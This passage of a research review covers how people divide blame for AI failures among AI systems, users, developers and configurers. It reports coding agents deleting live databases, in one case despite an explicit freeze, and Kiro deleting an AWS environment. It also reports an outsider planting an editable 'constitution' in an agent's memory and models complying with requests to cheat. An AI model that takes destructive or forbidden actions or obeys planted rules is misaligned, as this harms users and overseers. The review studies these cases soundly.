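*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this perception varies. In the study, 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each participant saw half of them, with a picture and a two-sentence description. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems' average ratings for agency ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Their ratings for experience,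 the capacity to feel, were much lower, between 5 and 17, and ChatGPT's was about the same as the rock's.

Ladak and colleagues also measured what they call moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. They asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest among the AI systems, at 55, close to a chimpanzee's score. The Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at 23.

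People tended to hold AI systems more responsible when they saw more mind in them, but the relationship was weak. Across all 14 systems, a rating 10 points higher for either agency or experience went with a rating about 3 points higher for moral agency. Together, agency and experience explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings. Cicero, for example, ranked first for agency but third from last for moral agency.

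Ladak and colleagues suggest that the harm a system could do also matters. A car can kill someone, whereas a program that plays Diplomacy can do little worse than win by deception. The chatbots Replika and Wysa, which offer companionship or mental health support and could do serious psychological harm, also scored fairly high. These ratings measure how suitable a target for blame each system seems before anything has gone wrong, rather than how much people blame it for a particular failure.

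### Giving an AI system a personality

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) began with a survey of 180 people, who read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling a user's Black friends as gorillas. On average, participants assigned 8% of the responsibility to the AI system, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. The AI system's share was about 4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of mind perception. To test whether apparent mind causes blame, researchers have to change how much mind the AI system appears to have.

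Joo then ran an experiment with 163 people. Some read about an AI system called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. Others read about the same system without a name or hobbies. In one story, the system gave high-status staff priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI system averaged 3.0 with the personality and 2.4 without it, a difference of about 11 points on a 100-point scale.

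When the AI system had a personality, people did not blame anyone else less. They blamed the programmer and the company slightly more, although the difference could be due to chance.

In a further experiment, describing the AI system as humanlike did reduce the company's share of the blame. Joo had 101 people again divide a fixed total of blame, this time for an AI system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version of the story said that the system was called Tony, liked to play the guitar, and could make "intentional decisions". With this description, the AI system's share was 10.2% instead of 5.8%, and the company's was 23.2% instead of 29.5%.

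This is weak evidence that a company can shift blame by making its AI system seem human. Because the total was fixed, Tony's extra share had to come from someone else. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Even then, participants held the company more than twice as responsible as Tony.

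Tony's description included the ability to make intentional decisions, so it may have suggested autonomy as well as mind. Tay's hobbies had nothing to do with allocating vaccines, so the experiment with Tay is the better test of whether personality alone affects blame.

### Can an AI system be reckless?

A person is reckless if they know that an action carries a serious risk and do it anyway. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) tested whether people apply this idea to machines. The researchers told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis calculates a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater and uses it regardless.

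What varied was how much Jarvis understood:

- The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health".
- A more advanced robot had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people think and feel.
- The most advanced robot also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery.

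Participants blamed the simplest robot less than the other two, and were much less willing to say it knew it was putting people's health at risk. They treated the other two robots alike, so adding emotions made no difference. Whether the fertiliser actually polluted the water also made no significant difference to how much they blamed the robot.

All three robots took the same risk without asking anyone, so the difference in blame cannot come from how freely they acted. The difference fits Malle and colleagues' condition that people can blame only something that is able to understand norms. But the more advanced robots gained several abilities at once, so participants may have blamed them because they understood pollution, understood people, or could hold a conversation.

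Participants still thought it was about equally wrong for each robot to use the fertiliser. They therefore judged the simplest robot's action to be wrong but largely excused the robot.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that a more advanced robot takes some blame away from the company that uses it, but their evidence is weak. Participants thought it was more wrong for the company to leave its fields to the simplest robot, but the difference in how much they blamed the company was not quite statistically significant. The company may also have seemed more careless for giving such a job to a robot with no concept of human health.

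### Explaining the output

Many AI systems can show users something about how they reached an answer. In theory, such an explanation could lead people to blame the system more by making it seem more capable. It could also lead them to blame the system less, because users who can see the reasons for a bad answer have a better chance of catching the mistake and less excuse for missing it.

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) studied this with an app that identifies mushrooms. In the first experiment, 410 people looked at 15 photographs and decided, with the app's advice, which mushrooms to pick. About half saw only the app's answer. The others also saw which parts of the photograph had most influenced that answer, and similar pictures from the app's training data. Everyone then imagined that they had given a friend a mushroom the app recommended,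 and that it turned out to be poisonous.

People who had seen explanations blamed the AI system slightly less, at 3.7 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference equal to about 7 points on a 100-point scale. There was no clear evidence that they blamed themselves more instead. Self-blame was 5.5 with explanations and 5.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not measure blame toward the developers, so it could not show whether some of the blame shifted to them.

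A second experiment, with 501 people, did include the developers and the friend. It also tested three kinds of explanation separately instead of combining two of them. This time, none of the explanations significantly changed how much participants blamed the AI system or themselves. Those who saw similar pictures blamed themselves slightly more, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

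These experiments therefore detected no increase in blame for anyone, though they may have given explanations little chance to have an effect. Participants saw explanations for the photographs in the task, but not for the imagined mistake that poisoned the friend. A user who had seen the app highlight a patch of moss instead of the mushroom would have had a much clearer warning.

The second experiment also offers little sign that people use AI as a scapegoat to protect themselves, because blame for the AI system was unrelated to self-blame, rather than higher when self-blame was lower. Participants who blamed the AI system more did tend to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. Some may have meant much the same thing by both, just as someone who blames a faulty car often means its maker.

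### Does autonomy or mind predict blame better?

None of these studies varied autonomy and mind independently in the same story, so the best available test is to compare effect sizes across studies. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, letting the AI system choose the means raised its blame by about 0.9 standard deviations. The effect of understanding in Kneer and Stuart's experiment was roughly 0.8, if the two advanced robots are treated as one group. Giving an AI system a personality had a much smaller effect in Joo's experiments, between 0.3 and 0.4.

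On these figures, autonomy predicts blame for the AI better than a human-like personality does, but no better than the ability to understand harm. The comparison is rough because Tay's hobbies raised perceived mind by less than one point on a seven-point scale, and a description that made Tay seem much more human might have had a larger effect.

The evidence that feelings matter is weaker than the evidence for understanding. In Joo's survey, people who thought an AI system could feel gave it more responsibility, and this link was stronger than the link with agency. But when Kneer and Stuart gave their robot something like emotions, the blame it received did not change. *Hazardous machinery* also found no evidence that perceived experience explains why people blame robots more than machines.

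Surveys that measure mind perception without changing it give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link with blame among their mock jurors. In the second mushroom experiment, participants who thought the app had a mind, had free will or could make its own decisions did not blame it more. But they were more likely to call it responsible for its actions, and participants who did so blamed it more. Leichtmann and colleagues see this as an indirect link between mind perception and blame, but a correlation cannot show that one leads to the other.

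Autonomy and mind are also hard to separate in a story. Carro and Lagnado wrote that their AI system "took the initiative", analysed its options and decided what to do, which a reader could take to mean that it had freedom, intelligence or intentions. They did not measure how much mind participants saw in the system, so the effect of its autonomy may partly be an effect of apparent mind. The experiments with "autonomous robots" support this possibility, since people who read that label also saw more agency.

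The effect of autonomy is even harder to separate from the effect of breaking a norm. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the AI system committed a crime when it was free to choose the means. Meier and colleagues found that people blame whichever party violated a norm, human or machine, so the crime could account for much of the rise in blame. A better test would let the AI system choose between lawful means and have one go wrong, for example by losing the user's savings on a reasonable investment.

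The wholesaler's agent falls between these cases. It chose for itself how to tidy the customer list, but deleting old records is not a crime and is sometimes what a company wants. If people blame an AI system for choosing freely, they should blame the agent a great deal. If they blame it for choosing something obviously wrong, the amount of blame will depend largely on whether they think any sensible assistant would have known to keep the warranties.

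## When do people blame themselves for failures of work done with AI?

Most of the participants described so far judged failures in which they had no part. In experiments where people judge their own failures, they judge themselves more gently than they judge others, as self-serving bias predicts. But they also take more responsibility when they work with an AI system than when they work with a human colleague, even though they have a motive to blame the machine.

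### A treasure hunt with a rigged result

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, tested the prediction with a real task. They had 31 students search for three hidden treasures using a phone app, which they introduced as an intelligent teammate. They then told each student that they had ranked either 1st or 68th out of 74 players, regardless of their performance. The students rated how much control they had felt over the game and whether the app had acted deliberately.

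On average, neither rating differed significantly between "winners" and "losers". Winners tended to report more control, as self-serving bias predicts, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The result also depended on how sociable the students were. Less sociable students felt more in control after winning than after losing. But they thought the app had acted less deliberately when they lost, which is the opposite of blaming it. Winning or losing made little difference among the more sociable students. Jia and colleagues suggest that sociable people see a technological teammate in more social terms, whatever the outcome.

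The experiment had 31 participants, so it could detect only large effects. Neither question was about blame, and a student could think that the app acted deliberately without thinking it did anything wrong. Losing a game also does little harm, so the students had little to excuse.

### An AI colleague at the bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, used a more serious but imaginary failure. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a team of two, either a human and an AI system or two humans, that processed loan applications at a bank. The team made a harmful mistake, and the bank's investigators could not tell which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the share assigned to the human or, in all-human teams, to the participant or the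 employee in focus.

| Study | Whom participants judged | Mistake | Share beside an AI system | Share beside a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7 |
| 2 | An employee | Falsified client finances | about 65 | 51.4 | 13 to 14 |
| 2 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11 |
| 3 | Themselves | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10 |
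| 4 | "Jo" | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9 |
| 4 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10 |

The human's share of the blame was higher when working with an AI system in all six comparisons. The effect was smallest in Study 1, where the researchers asked one question instead of averaging the answers to three. The amount of harm the mistake caused made no significant difference. Study 2 compared falsified finances, which led to loans that clients could not afford, with wrong file numbers, which only forced another team to work overtime.

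Participants did not always take more than half of the responsibility. In Study 1, they gave themselves slightly less than they gave the AI system. Most answers about all-human teams stayed fairly close to an even split. Participants disagreed much more about teams with an AI member, and in some comparisons their answers spread about twice as widely.

This spread fits a finding that *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites from earlier research. People tended to split responsibility for good outcomes between the human and the AI, but to blame bad outcomes on only one of them, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. Even when blame shifts towards the human on average, many people may therefore still mostly blame the AI.

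### Why the human's share rises

Nyilasy and colleagues think the human's share of responsibility rises because people see the AI system as less free to choose what it does. In Study 2, participants compared the autonomy of the two team members and rated the employee about 70 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system and 53 when it was another human. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point rise in the employee's responsibility.

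That leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have called the employee more autonomous to justify the split they had already made. Carro and Lagnado's story about the hacked bank accounts supports the explanation better, because the experimenters varied the AI system's autonomy themselves and participants blamed it more when it chose the means.

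Study 3 tested whether people take responsibility for mistakes because AI threatens their sense of worth. An employee who fears replacement, for example, might do so to show that her contribution matters. But participants felt no more threatened working with an AI system than with a colleague, and those who felt threatened took less responsibility.

In Study 4, participants saw less mind in the AI system (3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) than in a human colleague (4.6 to 5.0), but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility. The ratings averaged the ability to tell right from wrong with empathy, memory and planning, which could hide differences in how much each ability matters. Kneer and Stuart's study of potato-field robots suggests that understanding harm matters more than having feelings.

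The response scale may also have contributed. Participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members and could not blame the bank or the developer. A participant who thought that a machine cannot be responsible for anything had to give the points to the human, even if she would rather have blamed the company that supplied the software.

The researchers did not preregister the studies, so they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting the data. Six results in the same direction make a fluke unlikely. A bigger problem is that the participants had made no mistake themselves, and accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan had no consequences for them. A loan officer who had really approved the loans would remember what she had checked, and she might lose her job.

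In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, the effect of having an AI partner roughly offset self-serving bias but did not remove it. Participants took 8 to 10 points less responsibility when they imagined themselves in the team than they gave to Jo in the same position, and this gap was about the same whether the partner was a human or an AI system. People who imagined working with an AI system gave themselves 55.6 points, almost exactly what others gave Jo for working with a human. These results support a more modest conclusion than the paper's claim that the effect is strong enough to override the bias.

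### When the AI's advice becomes an excuse

People can also use an AI system to excuse themselves, especially if it supported what they did. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In the first, participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a Tesla to its "Assertive" driving mode and that the car then hit a pedestrian. They judged themselves slightly less harshly than Alex, at −32.6 compared with −36.0 on a scale from −50 (very bad, a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, a lot of praise). They also rated the car as slightly more capable of sensing and acting for itself when it was their own, at 3.9 compared with 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

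The second study varied what the AI system recommended. Participants imagined that they or someone called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger, and had consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice. Among those who read that the person kept $8, the ratings were:

| Delphi's view of keeping $8 | Rating of themselves | Rating of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

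Participants were gentler on themselves than on Riley when Delphi had approved, but harsher on themselves when it had objected. The presence of an AI system was therefore not enough for them to excuse themselves.

These findings are compatible with those from the bank because the two teams made different comparisons. Dong and Bocian compared how people judged themselves with how they judged others, while Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compared an AI partner with a human one. Dong and Bocian's stories had no human adviser, so they cannot show that an AI system is a better excuse than a colleague.

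*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared AI and human advisers, although its participants judged other people. When a decision-maker followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly less responsibility onto an AI adviser than onto a human one. The difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it was in the same direction as in the bank studies, so blaming an AI system seems to work slightly less well than blaming a person.

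*Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) asked 321 people, either as the person involved or as an observer, about decisions that a human and an AI system had made together. Overall, participants gave more of the responsibility to the AI system, whereas some other studies find that the human gets more.

People's beliefs about AI may explain some of this variation. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) gave 48 people stories about a human analyst who works with an AI system. Those who believed more strongly in perfect automation held the analyst less responsible and the AI system more responsible, both before and after they learned of an error. Perhaps they thought the analyst was entitled to rely on the system, though someone who thinks machines never fail might be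 expected to suspect the human.

Participants who considered themselves experts on AI also blamed the system more, but only after the error. Gonzalez and colleagues relied on self-ratings, so these participants may have known more about how such systems fail, or may only have been confident that they did. The sample was also small. Participants were judging an analyst in a story, so the study doesn't show whether the same beliefs make people excuse themselves.

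### Does AI weaken the sense of responsibility?

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI makes users feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions. The article's own study of self-driving cars only weakly supports this. People who trusted the car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take back control, but respondents overall said they accepted responsibility.

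Much of the other evidence is about the sense of agency, which the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* defines as the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. The review points to many studies in which automation reduced this feeling. But *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they are a central cause of what happens.

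In two experiments, people reported less responsibility when they worked with an artificial partner, but an indirect measure of agency rose. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others nearby. The cadets reported less responsibility with an AI system, but the indirect measure rose in the morally difficult cases.

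The other experiment, described in PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, paired people with a virtual partner called Bobby. They reported feeling less responsible when Bobby could also act, even though they knew Bobby was only software. The indirect measure was temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when one has caused the effect. This tendency was stronger when Bobby could act, so what people say about their responsibility may differ from how strongly they register their own part in events.

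*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how much choice a person needs in order to feel responsible. In a preregistered experiment, 274 people watched videos from a self-flying delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose from six possible actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever the person chose.

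Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another, so having two options was enough to preserve the sense of responsibility. Participants with one action could still reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions.

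In the drone experiment, participants who had a choice felt more responsible for the final crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. Similarly, Arnestad's participants blamed the owner of a car with a manual mode that nobody had time to use. The appearance of control seems to affect how people judge themselves as well as others. But every group in the drone experiment had the AI system, so the experiment shows how losing choices affects people's sense of responsibility, not how AI affects it in general.

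Other research covers how people act before anything goes wrong. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people divided $10 with a recipient and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it gave away less, and people who saw the AI system as more responsible were more likely to involve it. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking*, found that people took more risks when they cooperated with AI, and linked this to how responsible people felt.

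*AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with over 8,000 people, in which participants behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. They may have felt less responsible, but their dishonesty doesn't establish this, because delegation might also make cheating easier by sparing people from doing it themselves. Many participants later said they would rather do the task on their own.

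### Why people sometimes accept blame and sometimes pass it on

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies compare AI with different things. The experiment with Bobby compared a partner that could act with one that could not, and people can share responsibility with any active partner, human or artificial. The bank studies compared an AI partner with a human one. People may therefore feel most responsible when they work alone, less when they work with an AI system, and least when they work with another human, but none of these experiments compared all three.

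Timing may also matter. People can feel less responsible while they are deciding, because the AI system is also involved, and still accept a large share of the responsibility once they learn that the decision hurt someone. The dictator-game and honesty experiments studied people as they made the decision, while the bank studies looked at how they responded after learning of the harm.

Imaginary errors have no real consequences for participants, but that alone does not seem to explain why some accept blame. Dong and Bocian's participants excused themselves for imaginary errors, and the students who really lost a treasure hunt did not clearly blame the app. In the first mushroom experiment, where the choices were real but the poisoning was imaginary, participants blamed themselves more than the AI system. None of these people had actually harmed anyone, so the experiments provide little evidence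 about how users react when their own work has done real damage.

The clarity of the cause seems to matter more. The bank's investigators found nothing that pointed to either team member, and participants fell back on the idea that the human is normally in charge. Delphi's approval gave people a specific reason to share the blame. If so, a record of the AI system's advice could protect a user who followed it and count against one who ignored it. This explanation is still a guess, because no one varied the clarity of the cause while keeping the rest of the story the same.

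There is better evidence that the power to override the AI system matters. Besides the drone experiment, there is Liu and Li's *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), in which 300 people rated how responsible a human reviewer and an AI system were for a flawed legal decision. When the AI system only searched and organised documents, the reviewer averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale and the AI system 2.0. When the AI system did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, the reviewer's average fell to 3.9 and the AI system's rose to 4.8. Liu and Li changed the AI system's role and the reviewer's powers together, so their results don't show which of the two mattered.

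The bank stories did not specify who could overrule whom. Participants may have assumed that the human could reject the AI system's output but not a colleague's, which would be a sensible reason to hold the human more responsible. If so, the extra 7 to 14 points should shrink when the employee must accept the AI system's decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing this.

The effect of an audience is the least certain. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that self-serving bias is stronger when others are watching, when people acted freely and when their self-image is at stake. All three conditions are common at work and mostly absent from an anonymous online survey. Nyilasy and colleagues found in their first study that participants' general wish to look good did not explain the result. But wanting to look good to a researcher is a much weaker pressure than answering to a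 manager, and none of these experiments compared what people admit in private with what they admit in front of someone who could punish them.

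## How much blame reaches the people who configured, deployed or built the system?

The bank experiments did not let participants blame a developer, deployer or configurer. When experiments include a developer, people blame it heavily, sometimes more than anyone else. Few experiments give the configurer a separate role, so most of the evidence on configurers comes from real incidents.

### What configuring an agent involves

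A configurer's mistake in an agent's instructions, tools, permissions or approval steps can cause a failure that looks like the agent's own.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to email, chat and a computer's files. Twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent's instructions were in text files about its personality, its working rules and its user, which the software fed to the model at every turn. The agents could edit these files, and outsiders could influence them too. One outsider got an agent to store a "constitution" in its memory, a set of rules the outsider could keep editing. Anyone who saw the agent obey those rules without knowing where they came from might have thought it was misbehaving on its own.

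A missing tool can also look like bad judgment. In another of Shapira's cases, an agent had no tool for deleting emails. When someone asked it to keep a secret, it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. This was an absurd solution, but a delete function would have given the agent a simpler one.

Permissions limit how much damage a bad decision can do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, lists a Cursor coding agent that deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Hardly anyone could have stepped in that fast, but the backups would have survived if the agent hadn't had access to them. The same list includes an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a founder's live database despite an explicit freeze, which can happen when a freeze is only an instruction that the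 agent may not follow.

Approval steps take time, so people are tempted to switch them off. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live site and years of course data. Users can decide when Claude Code must ask for permission, but Grigorev had let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. He recovered the data with outside help and wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He was both configurer and user, so he had no colleague to blame for the settings, though he could have blamed the agent.

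In all these cases the agent performed the last, most visible step, so an observer has to look further back to find the configuration. Some people do, including one of Nguyen's mock jurors, quoted in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), who gave an AI system 35% of the fault for deleting files but added that it could do so only within the deployer's parameters. Lawyers may look there as well. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for handling harm by agents in court, treats the absence of spending caps, limits on authority or confirmation steps as possible grounds for liability.

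### Adding a careless developer

Another version of Carro and Lagnado's story about hacked bank accounts provides the clearest test of how a developer changes the division of blame. They gave about 160 people one of two stories that included the AI system's developer. In one, the user, Henry Brown, asks only for money, and the developer has neglected to run security tests that could have predicted the failure. In the other, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer has run the tests and learned that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors.

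The table compares the average blame with the ratings from the earlier stories, which had no developer.

| Party | Brown asks for money: no developer | Brown asks for money: careless developer | Brown orders the hacking: no developer | Brown orders the hacking: careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 36 | 87 | 88 |
| AI system | 74 | 68 | 47 | 49 |
| Developer | – | 82 | – | 78 |

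When Brown asked only for money, participants blamed the developer more than the AI system that had robbed the bank. Brown's blame fell by 13 points and the AI system's by 5. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the chain changes only how people judge the other humans in it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The drop in Brown's blame was barely significant (p = 0.044), the drop in the AI system's blame was not significant, and the two drops did not differ significantly. The story without a developer also mentioned Brown's political campaign, which the new story left out. The original 50 participants read about neither a campaign nor a developer. Compared with their ratings, blame in the story with the careless developer was about 9 points lower for Brown and about 10 points lower for the AI system, so the drop was about the same for both.

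Another detail probably worked in the opposite direction, by making Brown look worse. In the new story, he went grocery shopping and left the AI system unsupervised, although the developer said it expected users to watch the system continuously. The developer's carelessness may therefore have excused him more than the ratings suggest, though it didn't excuse him at all when he ordered the hacking.

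Participants blamed the developer who had seen the test results about as much as the one who had skipped the tests, even though they rated the first as better able to foresee the losses (81 points compared with 62). Under the Path Model, better foresight should have brought more blame. Perhaps participants thought a company should not benefit from ignorance it could have avoided. Or they may have put less blame on the developer who had seen the results because that story also had a malicious user. The stories differed in both the developer's knowledge and the presence of a malicious user, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

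### When people blame the makers

People also hold developers responsible in stories about other kinds of automation. Schoenherr and Thomson had university students judge operators, developers and AI systems in two experiments about automation failures, reported in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (2024). The students' responsibility ratings for the three parties added up to more than 100%, which Schoenherr and Thomson see as a sign that the students were not wholly rational. That seems too harsh, because it is reasonable to hold several parties highly responsible when any one of them could have prevented the loss.

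Schoenherr and Thomson also suggest that people who say they trust an AI system may really be expressing trust in its developers. Something similar could be true of blame, since blame for the mushroom app was linked to blame for its developers.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) supports this link with three studies in which 1,153 people judged an AI system, its developer and its user. Participants who stressed the system's agency when explaining their ratings blamed the developer more. Those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine tended to blame the developer less, which is evidence against the view that people shift blame to the maker once they have ruled out the machine. Some of these participants may have been reluctant to blame anyone.

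In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, the more unfair or harmful participants considered the outcome, the more they blamed designers and users, while their blame for the AI system hardly changed. The best predictor of blame for the system was whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense.

People who know a technology may also pay more attention to the people behind it. In *Where Responsibility Lies in Human-AI decision making*, Tsumura and Yamada (2025) analysed answers from 588 people about failures of assistance by AI systems and robots. Participants with prior knowledge of the technology assigned more responsibility both to it and to its developer or provider. Participants also assigned more responsibility to the developer or provider when the topic was very important to them.

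This fits Gonzalez's finding that self-described experts blamed the AI system more after an error. But Tsumura and Yamada treated "developer or provider" as one party, so their result does not show whether knowledgeable people distinguish a badly built system from a well-built one that somebody set up badly. At the wholesaler, that distinction would decide whether people blame the software company or the technician for the lost warranties.

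### Experiments that come close to a configurer

The second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* separates more roles than most. In it, 520 people answered questions about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and about three human parties: the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. In some versions, the system met two conditions that it did not meet in the others: it responded to the considerations that the people in charge would treat as decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to at least one person who understood its abilities, limits and likely effects.

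When the system's design failed to meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and the AI system did not change detectably. The effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The IT staff had also designed the whole system, so they were as much developers as configurers. Their job was broader than that of a technician who buys an agent and gives it the wrong permissions.

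*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* tested a case in which the user did some of the configuring. Participants in four countries read about Robin, who used either a standard language model or one personalised to Robin's own writing to produce a blog post full of harmful disinformation. In Britain, the United States and Singapore, personalising the model made no significant difference to how much participants blamed Robin. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model, but not significantly so once the researchers controlled for other factors. Personalisation changes how a model writes rather than what it has permission to do, so people might assign more blame to a configurer who gives a system access to a database.

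Other experiments measure what people do when they configure a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, give the full account of the 13 experiments that Rahwan summarises. In the first study, 597 people had to report ten die rolls, earning one cent for a reported 1 and up to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine do it and set it up in one of three ways:

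- They wrote a rule for what the machine should report after each possible roll.
- They chose the example data that would train it, which contained honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest reports.
- They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls, compared with 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training data, and 15% of those who used the dial. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think vague settings make cheating easier because people can profit from it without having to ask for it explicitly.

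Participants in these experiments did not judge the people who configured the system. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Brown less for a vague request than for an order to hack. If observers judge configurers the same way, they would blame a manager less for a sales agent's lies if the manager had set it to "maximise profit" than if the manager had written the lies into its instructions. The settings that make misconduct most likely could then also best protect the configurer from blame.

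The wording of a safeguard also matters. When Köbis and colleagues passed requests for full cheating to four language models, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and the others 98%. Of the warnings the researchers then added, an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's request, worked best across the models. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. These models are now old and newer ones may respond differently, but the result shows that a deployer could tell a system to be honest and still have taken a weak precaution.

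### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Accounts of the same failure can differ on its cause, as they did after an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in mid-December 2025. The interruption involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon develops, uses and sells. In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI.

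| | Financial Times and its sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system that lets customers explore their AWS costs | AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Scale | 13 hours | "Brief" and "extremely limited", with no customer enquiries |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; AWS has since made peer review mandatory |
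| Kiro's part | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | A coincidence; any tool or manual action could have caused the same issue |

Both accounts describe an interruption to the same service, involving an AI tool and broad permissions. Amazon's decision to require peer review fits the sources' claim that nobody had reviewed the change. In its public statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

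If the sources are right about that choice, their explanation is compatible with Amazon's. The sources start from Kiro's decision to delete the environment, and Amazon starts from the broad permissions that let it do so. Either narrower permissions or a better plan from Kiro would have prevented the deletion.

Amazon's comparison with other tools supports only part of its case. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, so the danger did not depend on AI. But to call the AI's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would also need to show that an engineer working by hand was about as likely to decide to delete it.

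"User error" also leaves unclear who made the mistake. A spokesperson told the technology site The Stack that users need to configure which actions Kiro can take, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon did not identify who had granted those permissions. If the engineer had, the user and the configurer were the same person. If an administrator had, the error was the administrator's, and the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could do.

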